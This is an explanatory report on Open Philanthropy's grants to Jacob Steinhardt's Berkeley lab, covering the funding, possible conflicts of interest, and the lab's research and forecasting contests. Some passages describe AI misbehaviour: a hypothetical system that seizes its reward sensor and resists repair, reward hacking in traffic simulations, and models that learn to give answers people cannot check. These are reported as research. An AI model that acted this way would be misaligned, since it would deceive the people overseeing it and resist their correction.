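# Open Philanthropy's grants to Jacob Steinhardt's Berkeley lab: aims and outputs

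## The grants and the reasons given for them

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaker that advised rich donors on where their money would do the most good. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Giving in the Light of Reason* dates the partnership's formal start to 2011, when Tuna joined GiveWell's board. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025 because it was increasingly working for donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

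Jacob Steinhardt is a machine-learning researcher who joined the faculty of the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 2019. His main research goal, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt*, is to make machine-learning systems reliable and aligned with human values. Between 2019 and 2025, Open Philanthropy paid for students, computing, operations and forecasting work connected with his group.

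Four terms recur in the grants and the work around them. Alignment, as Open Philanthropy defined it, is the problem of building AI systems that "robustly try to do what their designers intended", even once the systems are much more capable than the designers. Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data, whether by chance (fog on a camera) or because an adversary has altered an image to fool it. Value learning means getting a system to infer from data what people want, instead of following a goal written by hand. One method looks for a goal that would explain a person's behaviour. Preference aggregation means combining many people's differing wishes into one decision, as an election does.

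In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained why a philanthropist might care about such problems. He described a system that learns by maximising a reward signal. A capable enough version could take control of the sensor that reports the reward, set it to the maximum, and resist anyone who tried to repair it. This would be a mathematically correct solution, and it might never appear in testing, because the system would need more skill and more access to the world than it has in a test. Karnofsky thought researchers could already work on problems of this kind, including value learning and robustness to large changes in inputs.

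### The awards

The table sets out the awards that name Steinhardt or the lab. Three of the dates remain unconfirmed.

| Date | Amount | Recipient | Length | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed | $2,351 | Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt, Yi Sun and Alex Zhai | Not stated | Technology costs of studying robustness, especially to unforeseen adversaries |
| December 2019 | $1,111,000 | UC Berkeley | 3 years | Paying for student research on robustness, value learning, preference aggregation and other machine-learning topics |
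| August 2021 | $53,983 | UC Berkeley | 2 years | Development of a course on forecasting |
| March 2022 | $1,443,540 | Hofvarpnir Studios | 3 years | A computing cluster for the lab, also for use by the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Unconfirmed | $100,000 | Jacob Steinhardt | Not stated | Operational support for the lab |
| Unconfirmed | $100,000 | Forecasting Research Institute | Not stated | Collaboration with the lab on a forecasting benchmark for language models |
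| May 2025 | $2,587,634 | UC Berkeley | 3 years | Computing for the lab |

Five of these grants were for the lab or for Steinhardt's own work: the student grant, the course, the cluster, the operational support and the 2025 computing. They total $5,296,157. The two computing grants account for $4,031,174 of that, about 76%, and the student grant for about 21%.

Even the $5.3 million overstates the funding for the lab alone. Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* does not break down the funding between the lab and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a separate Berkeley research centre. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*, the 2025 award also serves "UC Berkeley affiliates", which could mean a handful of collaborators or many people. The course money that Open Philanthropy recommended supported joint work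 with Danny Hernandez and Yan Zhang. The figures are for money awarded, not money spent. The largest award runs until about 2028, so some of the research it will support has not been done yet.

The total leaves out two rows of the table. One is the $2,351 that reimbursed four people under a contract. Open Philanthropy did not say how they divided it. The other is the $100,000 that went to the Forecasting Research Institute for the forecasting benchmark. Open Philanthropy did not say whether any of it would reach Berkeley. The total also excludes payments to the forecasting company Hypermind for contests on AI progress.

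It is harder to decide whether to count the support Aditi Raghunathan received for postdoctoral research at Berkeley on adversarial robustness, a subject close to Steinhardt's. Open Philanthropy put the amount at $87,829 but did not name a host lab. It dated the support to August 2021 in a later notice of a grant for Raghunathan's work at Carnegie Mellon University. Neither source establishes that the Berkeley work took place in Steinhardt's lab, so the total excludes this support. Including it would add less than 2%.

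Open Philanthropy also funded other groups at Berkeley. Its list of grants there includes $11,955,246 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021, more than twice the total of the five awards to Steinhardt's lab, and $330,000 each for David Wagner and Dawn Song to work on adversarial robustness. Because several Berkeley researchers had Open Philanthropy funding for robustness work, it is harder to credit a result in that area to any one grant.

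### What the grant pages leave out

The public case for the 2019 student grant is two sentences long. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* says the money will let Steinhardt pay students to study the three named subjects (robustness, value learning and preference aggregation) as well as "other areas of machine learning". The last phrase could cover almost anything a machine-learning lab might do. Open Philanthropy's version adds that Daniel Dewey investigated the grant and that Berkeley staff reviewed the text before publication. Neither version says how many students the grant would fund, what would count as success, or why this lab was chosen over another.

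Open Philanthropy stated an expected benefit most clearly for its smallest award, $2,351 for technology costs. It wrote that the money would "accelerate progress in adversarial, worst-case robustness". As with the other grants, it did not say how anyone could tell whether this had happened.

The brevity was deliberate. In September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that the organisation had stopped writing in detail about every grant. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts that only outlined the case for AI work. Grant staff would now make their case in an internal document, and other staff would write the public text, which for many grants would give little beyond the date, amount, recipient and focus area. A reasoned argument for the 2019 grant therefore very probably exists, and the short public page is not evidence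 of poor reasoning. But it does prevent outsiders from comparing what the lab produced with what the funder expected.

Open Philanthropy's wider strategy suggests a partial test of whether the grants succeeded. Karnofsky wrote that much of the near-term goal was to increase the number of people, particularly those with strong technical backgrounds, who were thinking about how to reduce the risks. In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey, who investigated the 2019 grant, was not certain that field growth was the right strategy but noted that it "gives us something to measure and track". On that view, a grant for doctoral students could succeed through their careers even if their research came to nothing. This is an inference from general statements, and nobody at Open Philanthropy appears to have publicly applied the test to this lab.

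Neither Open Philanthropy nor anyone else appears to have published an evaluation of these awards. Good Ventures describes the 2025 computing award as following the March 2022 support, so presumably someone judged the earlier awards worth continuing. That is weak evidence of their value, since it comes from the same funder, which gave no reasons.

### An adviser as grantee

Steinhardt's connection with the funder predates the student grant by at least six years. Coefficient Giving's early overview, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, records a 2013 meeting at which Steinhardt, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei discussed strategy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. It lists Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, as a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt* names Open Philanthropy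 as a former employer. The Hertz Foundation profile still calls Steinhardt a technical adviser, but it may be out of date and does not establish whether he held the role in December 2019.

In May 2016, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) also described Amodei, Chris Olah and Steinhardt as "close friends" and identified them as the advisers consulted most on the future of AI. Karnofsky had met them through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

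Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years. He based this partly on a document on unsolved problems that the three advisers were writing with three other researchers. The group's combined views pointed to at least that figure, and Karnofsky wrote that different estimates from the advisers could have led to a much lower one. The estimate was one of the reasons Open Philanthropy made AI a priority, so Steinhardt had helped shape the judgement that led to the budget from which his Berkeley lab was later funded. None of this is evidence of impropriety. The grant came more than three years after Karnofsky's post, and Dewey, rather than Karnofsky, investigated it. Karnofsky's part in approving the grant is not public.

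The argument for relying on well-informed people who are also friends starts from expected value. In an April 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy on "hits-based giving", Karnofsky treated a grant certain to prevent 500 deaths as equal to one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. If a few successes account for most of the good, excluding the best-informed people because they are friends could mean missing those successes. The argument is stronger in a tiny field. When Open Philanthropy described alignment research to applicants for its AI fellowship, it named eight groups as examples, including Steinhardt's lab. With so few groups, almost anyone competent to advise on a grant would be a possible recipient or know one. Karnofsky also saw little overlap between the organisations worried about AI risk and people with substantial experience of mainstream machine learning, but Steinhardt belonged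 to both.

Berkeley also backed Steinhardt by appointing him to its faculty, as did Schmidt Sciences by awarding him an early-career fellowship in 2023. But the fellowship came after more than three years of Open Philanthropy's support, so it provides little independent support for the 2019 decision.

Karnofsky raised many of the objections himself. He conceded that the three advisers were junior and unrepresentative, and that relying on them too heavily was risky. A companion post described the risk of an "echo chamber" in which the closest technical advisers reinforced the funder's views. Karnofsky had tried to counter this by requesting 35 conversations with AI researchers outside the circle, making a particular effort to find sceptics. Twenty-five of the conversations took place, but a few prominent researchers whom the staff expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk.

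Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* requires grant investigators to tell decision-makers about relevant relationships before approval. Since August 2017, the organisation has generally kept those disclosures off its public grant pages, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy's 2025 summary of its conflict-of-interest rules includes close friends among the relationships investigators must list. The legal team can then require an independent reviewer, disclosure to the other approvers, or the investigator's withdrawal. It is not known whether the same rules applied in 2019 or whether anyone invoked them for this lab.

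Open Philanthropy's choice of Steinhardt looks easy to defend, but its failure to mention on the grant page that he had advised it is harder to justify. The full case for a grant may be too complex to publish, but that does not explain leaving out one line about his advisory role. Privacy is also a weak reason, as Karnofsky had already written about the friendship on the organisation's website.

### Few staff, changing budgets

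Personal knowledge counted for more because so few people were making the decisions. For a time after November 2022, only one person at Open Philanthropy worked mainly on funding technical safety research. The technical team publicly acknowledged that it had far too little capacity to cover its field. It had not had time to open application forms or get to know academics who might work on safety, and it could not properly review what large grants had produced. This lack of capacity is probably the simplest explanation for the missing evaluations. It also put researchers whom the staff did not already know at a disadvantage, however good their ideas.

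Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding rose and fell over the same years, peaking in 2022. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records $16,604,737 awarded through a single round of applications in April 2022, a month after the award for the Hofvarpnir cluster. A count of the public grant database in October 2024 found $28 million of technical safety grants so far that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do. Excluding those grants, funding had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The count sorted most grants by title alone. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff replied that $28 million was a modest underestimate, because two months of the year remained and some approved grants were not yet on the website. The benchmark collaboration with the Forecasting Research Institute was part of this shift towards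 testing, as Open Philanthropy funded it through a call for benchmarks of language-model agents on consequential real-world tasks.

Growth had resumed by late 2025, when Mox's *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A with Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau* advertised several new grantmaking jobs and described technical grantmaking as having "grown rapidly, from $40M". In 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that two grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million over two years for one organisation, Redwood Research, about 13 times the combined value of the lab's five awards. A shortage of staff still limited grantmaking. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 appeal for applicants, estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

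## The research compared with the stated aims

No evaluation has been published, so an outsider can only compare the lab's papers with the three subjects that Open Philanthropy named in 2019. The papers match robustness well, value learning partly and preference aggregation poorly.

### Robustness

Researchers usually protect an image classifier, a model that labels pictures, from doctored images through adversarial training. At each step, they run an attack on the current model and train the model on the altered images, so they have to choose the kind of attack in advance. Under the most common rule, called L∞, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount. The model becomes good at ignoring changes of that kind, but it isn't trained on images that an attacker has warped or covered with fog. Those changes can alter some pixels by far more than the limit and still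 leave the subject easy to recognise.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how well image classifiers withstand unforeseen attacks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They built four new attacks, based on fog, snow, JPEG compression and Gabor noise (a patterned texture), and added two existing ones. In the snow attack, for example, a program adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes to push the classifier towards a particular wrong label, whereas random snow did little harm.

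Some attacks are stronger than others, so raw accuracy would be misleading. Kang and colleagues instead compared each model with models trained on the attack in question. For each attack, they added up the model's accuracy at six chosen strengths, divided this by the total for the best models trained on that attack, and multiplied by 100. A score near 100 means that the model withstands the attack about as well as if it had been trained on it. The overall score is the average for the six attacks.

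The team trained 48 models on 100 categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. An undefended model had an overall score of 14.0. Training against L∞ attacks with a limit of 4 raised this to 42.3, with a score of 72.1 against L∞ attacks alone. Raising the limit to 16 increased the L∞ score to 89.1 but cut the overall score to 37.5. Testing only against L∞ attacks would have missed the model's decline against the other attacks.

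The best single defence scored 50.7. It trained the model against attacks that limit the total size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, and it cut accuracy on ordinary images from 86.7% to 76.8%. Combining both kinds of training doubled the computing and added 0.2 points. AugMix, which mixes random alterations into the training images and involves no attacker, raised another model's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

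Six attacks are only a sample of possible attacks, and they stop being unforeseen once a developer trains on them, which Kang and colleagues asked people not to do. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) later formally defined an unforeseen attacker as one that can do everything the defender planned for and more. This definition is narrower than what Kang and colleagues tested, because a fog attack need not include the attacks used in training.

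### Value learning

Designers who cannot easily measure what people want often reward something easier to measure. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the effects of this in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They defined a "true" goal for each simulation and a total of nine flawed substitutes, or proxies, across the four. They then trained networks on the proxy rewards by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and scored them on the true goals.

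In one of the simulations, cars join a motorway from a ramp. The true goal includes short journeys, and the proxy replaces journey time with average speed. The network controls some of the joining cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp. This raised average speed, because the cars on the main road greatly outnumbered those waiting and no longer had to slow down. It also raised average journey time, because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

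In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true goal. In four of those the decline was abrupt, so a designer watching the trend in smaller networks would have little warning. Most of the proxies also correlated positively with the true goal, so checking the correlation beforehand would not have exposed the problem. Pan and colleagues tried to catch bad behaviour by comparing a network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

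How bad these failures are depends partly on what the researchers defined as the true goal. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the overall level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true goal included the political damage from acting before the public could see much infection. Many people would prefer this policy. The traffic example is more convincing, because hardly anyone would want cars to be kept from joining a motorway.

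None of this is value learning in the strict sense. It is more a demonstration of why someone might want it. Later work suggests that learning the goal does not remove the problem either. Developers now commonly train a reward model on people's preferences and then tune a language model to score well on it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits such a reward, r, into two parts:

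r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is a feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α is the weight on q. Tuning favours answers with high s as well as those with high q. In a simple worked example, tuning lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues came closer to the stated aim in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). They collected more than 130,000 examples of everyday moral judgements, covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and common sense, and tested whether language models could predict them. The best model averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on a harder one, against 24.2% for guessing. Another model, trained to rank situations by how pleasant they are, rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000. These scores are for 2020 models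 and are no guide to current ones. *EALM* (2023) recast the dataset as questions and answers, partly because the original structure was awkward for AI models. Predicting a moral judgement is also different from acting on it, and Hendrycks and colleagues presented the dataset as a way to measure ethical knowledge, not to instil it.

### Preference aggregation

The moral-judgement dataset could have led to work on the third aim, preference aggregation, but it was designed mainly around scenarios on which people agreed. Hendrycks and colleagues had several people label each short scenario and discarded those with low agreement. For longer scenarios, taken from a Reddit forum, they required at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. This makes sense for a test that needs right answers, but preference aggregation starts with the cases where people disagree. They did keep about 1,000 contentious scenarios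 to test whether models could tell them from clear ones, which doesn't require a model to resolve the disagreement. The best model scored 69%, where chance is 50%.

*Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* by Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues (2021), a work of economic theory, comes closest to this aim. It is about platforms such as Lyft or Airbnb, which match customers with providers and set the payments between them. An outcome is stable if nobody would rather drop out and no two people would rather deal with each other on different terms.

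Jagadeesan and colleagues' measure, Subset Instability, compares what each group of participants gets now with the most they could get by matching among themselves, and takes the largest shortfall. Suppose a customer values a job at 2 and doing it costs the provider 1. Any price from 1 to 2 is stable. At a price of 3, the pairing still creates as much value as possible, but the customer loses 1 and would leave. Subset Instability is then 1, the subsidy the platform would have to pay to keep the customer.

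The platform starts without these values and has to estimate them from noisy feedback. For every possible pairing, the algorithm keeps a range of plausible values. In each round it uses the top of every range as the true value, computes a stable set of matches and prices, observes the results and narrows the ranges. This leads it to try pairings on which it has little data. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, total instability over T rounds grows no faster than N√(nT), where N is the number of participants and n is the most that arrive in any round. The average per round therefore shrinks towards zero. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case unless people's preferences have some structure.

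The platform turns many people's wishes into a single outcome, but each person cares only about their own match and payment, and money can make up for a worse match. Neither is true when a society chooses one set of rules for an AI system that everyone will live with. Later work has stayed within the theory of markets, such as *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025), in which matched pairs play a game against each other. The lab appears to have largely dropped preference aggregation as a subject in its own right, which the grant's broad wording allowed.

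### Computing and the move to language models

The 2019 robustness work was about image classifiers. The moral-judgement dataset of 2020 used text, and by the end of 2022 the lab was studying the internals of language models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) asked in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* whether one can identify what a model represents as true without relying on what it writes. A model trained on human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model rewarded for answers that look right to people may learn to produce errors they cannot detect.

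Their method starts with a yes–no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and writes it out twice, once answered "yes" and once "no". The researchers run the model on both versions and record its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes the text. They subtract the average of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that the answer word itself gives less away. Finally they fit a simple formula that turns each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. They use no correct answers for this. The formula only has to make the following quantity small:

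[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is large when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second penalizes the trivial solution of giving both statements 50%.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a similar formula fitted with the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method applied to its activations stayed above 80%. This suggests that the model's activations contained correct answers it did not give, but two findings weaken this evidence. Most of the other models were hardly affected by the misleading questions, and Burns and colleagues noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar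 format may have caused the drop.

A deeper problem is that the formula doesn't refer to truth. Any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair would satisfy it perfectly, such as being what most people believe or what a character in the prompt would say. The formula also doesn't identify which of the two groups is the true one. For simplicity, Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. Critical papers soon followed, including *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) and two that it cites, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*. The experiments show that activations contain usable information about the right answer, but not that the method has found the model's beliefs. Burns and colleagues did not test it on models that were actively lying.

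*LatentQA* by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) describes a way to get sentences, rather than a single probability, from a model's activations. The training data come from prompts such as an instruction to be a pirate followed by a question about the colour of the sky. The researchers record the model's activations and have a second language model write questions and answers about the first model's behaviour, for example that it will talk like a pirate. They train a copy of the first model, called the decoder, to answer those questions from the activations. In some examples they withhold the activations for the instruction itself, because the decoder could otherwise read the word "pirate" from them. The dataset has 16,732 examples.

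In one test, a model had a hidden instruction to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. The decoder received only activations from the user's side of the conversation, while GPT-4 could read the whole exchange. The decoder's answers still led to the right scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4's. On an easier list that mixed scientists with politicians and fictional characters, the decoder's lead was only 2.7 points.

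Other researchers have since built on this. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) feeds activations into a decoder in the same way. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on about a million examples, including the original instruction data, and tested them on much less familiar tasks. One task was to find a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. Their decoder found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique for reading a model's internals. On three of four tasks, the new decoders matched or beat every other method in the comparison.

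It is less clear how far the answers can be trusted. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, lists the decoder's ability to generalize as a remaining problem. The title of *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises another worry, that a decoder might give a good answer by working out what the prompt said, without learning anything special about the model. The secret-word test is some evidence against that, since the word was not in the prompt.

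### Who paid for the papers

The acknowledgements are the most direct public evidence connecting the grants to the research.

| Paper | Open Philanthropy support named | Other funding named |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, on unforeseen attacks | A grant to Kang, Sun and Steinhardt | US National Science Foundation (NSF), Simons Foundation |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, on moral judgements | A fellowship for Hendrycks | Long-Term Future Fund, NSF |
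| Jagadeesan and colleagues, on matching markets | None | Soros fellowship, NSF, Vannevar Bush fellowship |
| Pan and colleagues, on flawed rewards | Support for Steinhardt | NSF, JP Morgan fellowship |
| Burns and colleagues, on latent knowledge | A fellowship for Burns | None |
| Pan and colleagues, on *LatentQA* (2024 version) | None | Vitalik Buterin and Miller fellowships |

Four of the six name Open Philanthropy, but none identifies the 2019 student grant or the Hofvarpnir cluster. The clearest link is to the smallest award, a $2,351 contract for work on "unforeseen adversaries". The contract names all three people whom the robustness paper lists as supported by Open Philanthropy. That paper first appeared in August 2019, four months before the student grant, so it is very probably referring to the contract. The contract can hardly have covered the full cost of training 48 models on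 machines with eight graphics processors each. Kang and Sun did part of the work at OpenAI, which may have supplied some of the computing.

The paper on flawed rewards is the most likely to have come from the student grant. It came out in January 2022, within the grant's three years, and credits Open Philanthropy with supporting Steinhardt. But the grant was meant to pay for students, and the acknowledgement does not link Open Philanthropy to either Pan or Bhatia. The fellowships for Hendrycks and Burns went to them as individuals and were separate from the lab's grants.

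A grant may have supported a paper that does not acknowledge it. The matching-markets paper names no funding for Steinhardt, and authors can easily forget to acknowledge a computing cluster. Dates are sometimes more conclusive. *LatentQA* first appeared in December 2024, so the computing award of May 2025 could not have supported its original results. The 2026 version adds experiments on Gemma 3, a family of models described in 2025, and the award could have helped with those.

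Even complete funding records would not show what the grants caused. Hendrycks also had an NSF fellowship and might well have built the same dataset without the one from Open Philanthropy. Other groups were working on related problems, sometimes with Open Philanthropy's money, so some of this research might have been done elsewhere if the Berkeley lab had received nothing. For example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) came from outside the lab and also lists Open Philanthropy in its acknowledgments.

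This comparison is also subject to selection bias, because the papers discussed here are the ones that best fit the stated aims. A grant covering most of machine learning will nearly always produce a few papers that fit. Projects that failed, or that students abandoned before publishing, are missing because they left no paper acknowledging the grant.

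## Forecasting AI progress: the contest, the course and the benchmarks

Some of the lab's work from these years fits only the catch-all "other areas of machine learning", not any of the three subjects that Open Philanthropy named in 2019. It includes two benchmarks that test language models on knowledge and problem-solving. Steinhardt then used the benchmarks to measure how well people could predict the pace of AI progress.

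### MMLU and MATH

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test now known as MMLU. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects, by hand from free online sources such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. One of the easier questions asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76 (the correct answer), 22 and 23. A law question asks whether a salesman who ignored a "no salesmen" sign can recover damages from a householder whose buried explosives injured him.

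Random guessing scores 25%. The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, did no better, while the largest reached 43.9%. Online workers with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated from real exam results and educated guesses that experts would score about 89.8%. They also found GPT-3 poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence did not match how often it was right. Its average confidence in a subject could differ from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points.

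The second test, MATH, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions and is not multiple choice. In one example from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the model must work out how many different groups of two he can choose. He can choose two yellows (one group) or two different colours out of four (six groups), so the answer is 7. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, allowing for differences in formatting.

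The best model scored 6.9%. Six university students each tried 20 problems, with an hour and no calculator, and scored between 40% and 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, on current trends, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to reach 40%, while GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹². They concluded that researchers would need new algorithms as well as bigger models. They also found that models did worse when they wrote out their working before answering.

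### The 2021 contest

*Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), a post on Steinhardt's blog Bounded Regret, introduced six questions that the lab had commissioned professional forecasters to answer. Two were about geopolitics. Each of the other four asked for the best score that any AI system would have reached on a benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The lab chose MATH, MMLU, adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests image classifiers on pictures that an attacker has altered, and Something Something v2, which tests how well models recognise actions in short videos.

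The forecasters took part through Hypermind, a forecasting company. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years, with more for the later dates. Forecasters assigned probabilities to the full range of possible scores, and Hypermind paid them using a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

The Brier score, a common rule for yes–no questions, shows why this works. The penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Someone who believes an event has probability p but reports q can expect a penalty of:

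p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% but reports 90% to look bold adds 0.04 to the expected penalty. The contest asked for ranges of scores, but the same principle applies.

The first results came in after June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
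|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat above the forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat below the forecast |

The forecasters had considered the MATH and MMLU results very unlikely. The results on the other two benchmarks were less surprising. Steinhardt concluded that capabilities had advanced faster than expected and robustness more slowly, though the conclusion about robustness is based on a single benchmark.

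The MATH figure partly reflects luck. Google published the 50.3% result on 30 June, the day the question closed. If it had waited a day, the answer would probably have been close to the old record of 7%, and the forecast would have looked too high. The longer-range forecast is better evidence that the forecasters underestimated progress. They had expected 52% by June 2025, and a model came within two points of that three years early.

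Hypermind's website may also have made the forecasters look worse than they were, because on some questions it limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his MMLU forecast would have covered the result without this limit, but he didn't think his MATH forecast would have. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026. They worked without the limit, yet the 2022 result of 50.3% was still around the 75th percentile of their range for 2026. Steinhardt had done no better himself. In 2021 he found the forecast of 52% by 2025 surprisingly high, and he wasn't sure that the top of his own range would have reached 50%.

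### Later rounds

By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the latter from OpenAI's GPT-4. This time Steinhardt had published forecasts of his own a year ahead. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. He ranked the forecasters as follows:

1. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, with Steinhardt himself about level
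2. AI experts in a separate 2022 tournament
3. Superforecasters in the same tournament, meaning generalists with strong track records
4. The Hypermind forecasters

Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU. They had less excuse than in the first year, because Steinhardt had said publicly, while the question was still open, that their median MMLU forecast of 72.5% looked too low. He reasoned that just combining the strengths of two existing models would give about 74%.

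The ranking is rough, and Steinhardt graded his own forecasts. It covers only two benchmarks, both of language models, so one unexpectedly good model could make a forecaster wrong on both. The separate tournament had no questions about 2023. Steinhardt judged its 2024 forecasts against what Metaculus users expected in August 2023, which favours anyone who agreed with Metaculus.

Steinhardt does not appear to have published results for 2024 or 2025. The MATH forecast for 2025 was far too low, because the 2023 score had already passed the top of its range, about 60%. By 2025 a model had scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the test. The exact official score would depend on the rules. In August 2023, for instance, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs scored 84.3% on MATH, and people argued over whether it should count. Some said that running programs makes many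 competition problems easy, because a computer can try every possibility. Others said that nothing in the wording of Metaculus's own question about MATH ruled it out.

### Who paid for the forecasts

Open Philanthropy funded the contest, according to Steinhardt, but not through its grants to the lab. For years an outsider would have had trouble finding this out. It came up incidentally in an online discussion that began in December 2025. A commenter had searched Open Philanthropy's grants for Steinhardt's name, found nothing suitable, and written that it probably hadn't paid for the forecasts. Steinhardt replied that it had, and guessed that the commenter had missed the payment because the money went directly to Hypermind.

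Two contracts, both dated March 2021, could have funded the contest. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* records $147,180 to support "forecasts on AI development". Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* records $121,124 for a tournament run with Metaculus on hardware, benchmarks, research trends and economic effects. The first is the better fit, because the second was for a joint project that Steinhardt's account of the contest doesn't mention. But neither description names Steinhardt or the questions, and the second does cover benchmarks, so the public record doesn't settle which contract funded the contest. The six prize pools of $5,000 total $30,000, about a fifth of the larger contract and a quarter of the smaller, so either contract must have paid for much more than prizes, possibly including forecasts unrelated to the lab.

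Steinhardt also guessed that the main effect of the money was that the lab used Hypermind instead of Good Judgment, a rival company that employs superforecasters. If he was right, the contest would have gone ahead without the money, which may not have led to better forecasts. Looking back, Steinhardt thought that the Hypermind forecasters either weren't very good at AI questions or weren't trying hard enough. Good Judgment might not have done better, though, since the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also expected too little progress.

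### The forecasting course

The course grant came from a programme for new university courses on subjects relevant to Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, including AI alignment, biological risks and effective altruism. The programme preferred courses likely to attract many students but would also fund small seminars. It later listed "Forecasting" among the courses it had supported. Steinhardt's class notes cover the methods that professional forecasters use, such as starting from how often similar events have happened and extending past trends.

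Unusually for the money connected with the lab, this grant required reports that could show whether it had worked. Open Philanthropy asked course grantees to send it the syllabus, enrolment figures, student evaluations and a short account of how the teaching had gone. It also hoped they would teach the course at least three times. The syllabus is public, but the enrolment figures and evaluations do not seem to be, so outsiders can learn little about what students got from the course.

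### Language models as forecasters

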